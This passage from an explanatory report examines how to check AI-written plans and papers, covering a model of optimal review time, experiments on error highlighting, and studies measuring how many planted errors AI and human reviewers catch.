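Such a small sample can't catch many false papers. About one audit in three led to a lab's removal, but most of the benefit came from greater effort by the audited labs' parent and child labs. Barnett and colleagues assumed this increase in effort rather than measured it. They also assumed that auditors could see a lab's true error rate, although adding random errors of up to about 20% to the auditors' counts made no difference.

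Auditing one of an AI system's plans won't change how it writes the next one unless someone changes its instructions or training. But audits might lead the person who submits the next plan to read it more closely first. To get this effect, a team has to hold people responsible for the errors that audits find in the AI-written work they submit.

### How much to check as errors become rare

If an AI system improves until only 1% of its drafts contain an error, a reviewer might reasonably check less. Lijo proposes a model for deciding how much less. A draft contains a serious error with probability *q*. If there is one, the time needed to find it is random, with an average of κ minutes. An error that the reviewer finds costs *R* minutes to repair, and one that gets through costs *c* minutes later. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average.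 The best checking time is then:

*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*₀), where *q*₀ = κ/(*c* − *R*)

If *q* is below *q*₀, the reviewer shouldn't check at all. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it costs ten hours, so *q*₀ is 0.85%. The formula then gives these results:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors caught | Errors released per 1,000 drafts |
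|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0% | 5 |

As the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the number of errors released stays the same because the reviewer checks less to save time. The detection rate falls from 97% to 15%, even though the reviewer is behaving sensibly. A low detection rate therefore doesn't always mean the reviewing is bad, although it would if missed errors did much more harm than the reviewer thinks.

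The model also predicts that reviewers who trust the AI too much work faster but miss more errors. If they believe the error rate is a tenth of its true value, and the true rate is well above *q*₀, they save about 12 minutes per draft but lose 33 overall once missed errors are counted. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses them only 7 minutes. By the rule of three, a team would need about 350 clean drafts in a row before it could justify not checking at all.

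The exact numbers hold only if detection follows the random-search curve. With other curves, the formula no longer gives the best checking time, but too much trust still never reduces the number of missed errors. The model also allows at most one serious error per draft, which is unrealistic for a long plan.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers, using the briefs with nine figures. Lijo told the reviewers that each lookup would take three minutes and a missed error would waste ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. When Lijo also told them the true error rate, they checked more as it rose. But 96% of the reviews checked either nothing or everything, whereas the model predicts that checking increases gradually.

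When 30% of drafts had an error but reviewers had been told the rate was 3%, they made about seven fewer lookups per draft. Errors got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when reviewers knew the true rate. Reviewers corrected every error they looked at, so the errors that got through were all ones they hadn't checked. Errors still got through in 17.5% of briefs when reviewers were instructed to treat the stated rate as unverified.

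The test provides no direct evidence about people, because it used one AI model that followed costs written into its instructions. Human reviewers rarely know the error rate or the cost of a missed error. The model also leaves out the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### Highlighted passages

Software can also direct a reviewer's attention to particular passages. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment at the consulting firm Accenture. According to Fortune (2024), 140 research professionals took part. Each had to write two executive summaries of company profiles, using text from ChatGPT. One group saw the text without highlighting. A second group saw highlights on possible errors, plus a list of information that ChatGPT had left out. The third group saw all of this plus highlights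 on statements that were probably correct.

| | Omissions detected | Extra time compared with no highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| **No highlighting** | 17% | |
| **Errors and omissions** | 54% | No significant difference |
| **Errors, omissions and correct statements** | 48% | 43% on one task, 61% on the other |

People without highlighting also missed 31% more errors on the first task and 10% more on the second. Marking the correct statements seems to have taken extra time without helping. Participants failed to deal with about half of the omissions, which is surprising given that the missing information was listed directly below the text.

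The researchers deliberately left some errors unhighlighted, because a real tool would miss some too. Trusting the highlighting might lead readers to check unmarked text less carefully. The article doesn't give a separate detection rate for the unhighlighted errors, so we can't tell whether this happened. Readers could have done worse on unmarked text despite the overall gain. People also helped produce the highlights, which may have made the highlights more accurate than an automatic tool's.

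### AI reviewers as a first pass

An AI reviewer can read a whole proposal and list suspected flaws for a person to check. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI configurations, including two commercial review tools. The best configuration caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all eleven together caught 93.

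The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. To create one of them, Litvak removed a paper's statement that the study reported all its measures and exclusions, along with the details of its preregistration, a public plan made before the data are collected. Without these, readers can't tell whether the researchers reported only the results that worked.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The system that caught 71 planted errors made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Its other comments may have been real problems in the original papers, trivial points or mistakes. Together, all eleven configurations produced 3,641 comments, including duplicates. A person spending one minute on each would need about six hours per paper, so catching 93 errors this way would not save a reviewer much time.

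The 71% can't be compared with the 29% that human reviewers found in the first *BMJ* paper. The errors and papers were different, and Litvak made the errors harder to find after the AI systems caught nearly all of the first set. The tests also used models from March to June 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Two other studies found similar detection rates. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the best system caught 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight fields, and six models together caught 83.3%. The best system reads one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims, which could help it catch flaws spread across a paper. The same model caught 59.8% when given the whole paper at once. When the public used the system, approving votes on its comments outnumbered disapproving ones by 1.44 to 1. Most complaints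 were about false alarms and minor points.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers and gave AI reviewers both the altered and the clean copies (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). The best system caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to the clean copies were clearly false. But when the stronger systems objected to mathematics, 30% of their objections were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers. A person could therefore check mathematical objections first, or treat them with more caution.

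Misrepresented sources were the hardest errors to catch in astrophysics. The researchers' own system, which is required to download and read the cited papers, caught 47% of these errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. A coding agent they tested could have downloaded the papers but never did. A team that wants an AI reviewer to check sources should therefore require it to download and read them, and confirm that it did.

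Planted errors have a definite location and a right answer, while many of experts' objections are matters of judgement. Kim and colleagues compared human and AI reviewers' comments on the *Nature*-family papers. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human had raised, about the same as a second human (25.8%). Three AI reviewers together raised only 46.3%. Tests that use planted errors may therefore make a group of AI reviewers look more thorough than the group would be on real work.

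The AI reviewers also found problems that people had missed. About 26% of their points matched nothing in the human reviews, and experts judged 82% of those points correct. Overall, 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' comments were correct, compared with 92.3% for the top-rated human on each paper. Kim and colleagues found a higher share of mistakes than Zubeldia and colleagues did, but they used older models and had scientists judge every comment. Zubeldia and colleagues relied on AI judges and left out objections that were open to interpretation.

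AI reviewers make the same points as one another more often than human reviewers do. When Kim and colleagues paired each comment in one review with each comment in another, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% from two people. The gap is partly due to the AI reviews having at most five comments, which leaves fewer mismatched pairs. Still, adding a person to an AI reviewer will probably produce more new objections than adding a second AI. Capture-recapture with two AI reviewers would also probably underestimate the remaining flaws, because their lists overlap so much.

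### Random checks where the AI flags nothing

If people read only the passages an AI reviewer has flagged, they can't catch what it missed or find out how much it missed. Suppose it flags 30 of a plan's 200 claims, including three of the four false ones. The people who check the flags find three errors and may think the process is working well, but the fourth false claim is among the 170 that nobody reads.

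A random check of 20 unflagged claims has only a 12% chance of finding the error that the AI reviewer missed. But across 50 similar plans, the team will check 1,000 unflagged claims and find about six errors. That suggests an error rate of about 0.6% among unflagged claims, or one per plan, which means the AI reviewer catches about three of every four errors. The team can then decide whether that is good enough. Random checks could also reveal a drop in the catch rate after a model update, though only after many plans.

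The checker shouldn't know which claims the AI reviewer flagged, so the team should mix some flagged claims into the sample. Otherwise, the checker may assume the unflagged ones are sound.

Like any claim-by-claim check, this can't reveal omissions. To find those, the team could keep a list of what such a plan should contain, as lawyers do with a playbook, and check random items from the list against the plan. This could catch the kind of flaw that every system in Litvak's test missed, but only if someone had thought to put the missing item on the list.

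### Planted flaws as a routine test

A team can measure its human reviewers the way researchers do, by planting flaws in some of the proposals they review. If reviewers find 24 of 40 planted flaws, their detection rate is about 60%. The team can then use capture-recapture again, with the planted flaws as the marked animals, to estimate how many real flaws the reviewers missed. If they found 12 real flaws in the same proposals, there were probably about 20, so about 8 remain.

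Measuring reviewer accuracy precisely takes many planted flaws. If reviewers catch 60% of 40 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% on short proposals to 50% on long ones, a team would need nearly 400 planted flaws in each group. A large company could plant that many over a year, but a small team could probably detect only a much bigger drop.

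The estimate of real flaws works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. Planted flaws that are too easy to find, like Litvak's first set, would make reviewers look better than they are. Reusing real flaws that earlier reviews missed would help. So would planting flaws of varying difficulty, as Zubeldia and colleagues did. To measure false alarms, the team could also add true but surprising statements, as Peh and colleagues do.

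Reviewers may also catch a larger share of flaws when they expect planted ones and see flaws more often. This is useful in practice, but the measured rate would then overstate the share they catch in proposals without planted flaws. The team needs a reliable record of every planted flaw so that someone can remove any the reviewers missed before the proposal goes ahead.
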